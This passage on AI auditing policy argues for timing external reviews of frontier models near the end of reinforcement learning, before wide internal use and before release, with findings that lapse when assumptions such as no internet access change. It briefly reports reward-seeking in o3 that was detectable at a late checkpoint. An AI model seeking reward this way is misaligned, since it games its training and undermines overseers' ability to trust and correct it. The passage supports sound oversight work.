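Before a model is widely used inside the company, the developer can still easily limit it to a few staff. OpenAI now requires its models to pass alignment tests at this point, and an outsider could check whether those tests are any good. Transluce's pilot on OpenAI's alignment tests could help with that check.

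The review before release should concentrate on safeguards and on questions left open earlier. Reviewers should also state when their conclusions expire. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. For example, a conclusion that a model can't do much damage might hold only while the model has no internet access. If the developer adds a web browser in the next update, it would need a new review of only that part.

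A developer that can host only two reviews should probably have one near the end of reinforcement learning, before wide internal use, and the other just before release. The reward-seeking in o3 was much easier to detect at a late checkpoint than at an early one, so a review in the first weeks of post-training might have found little. Waiting makes it more expensive to return to an earlier checkpoint, but the developer can still go back before hundreds of staff and thousands of agents start using the model.
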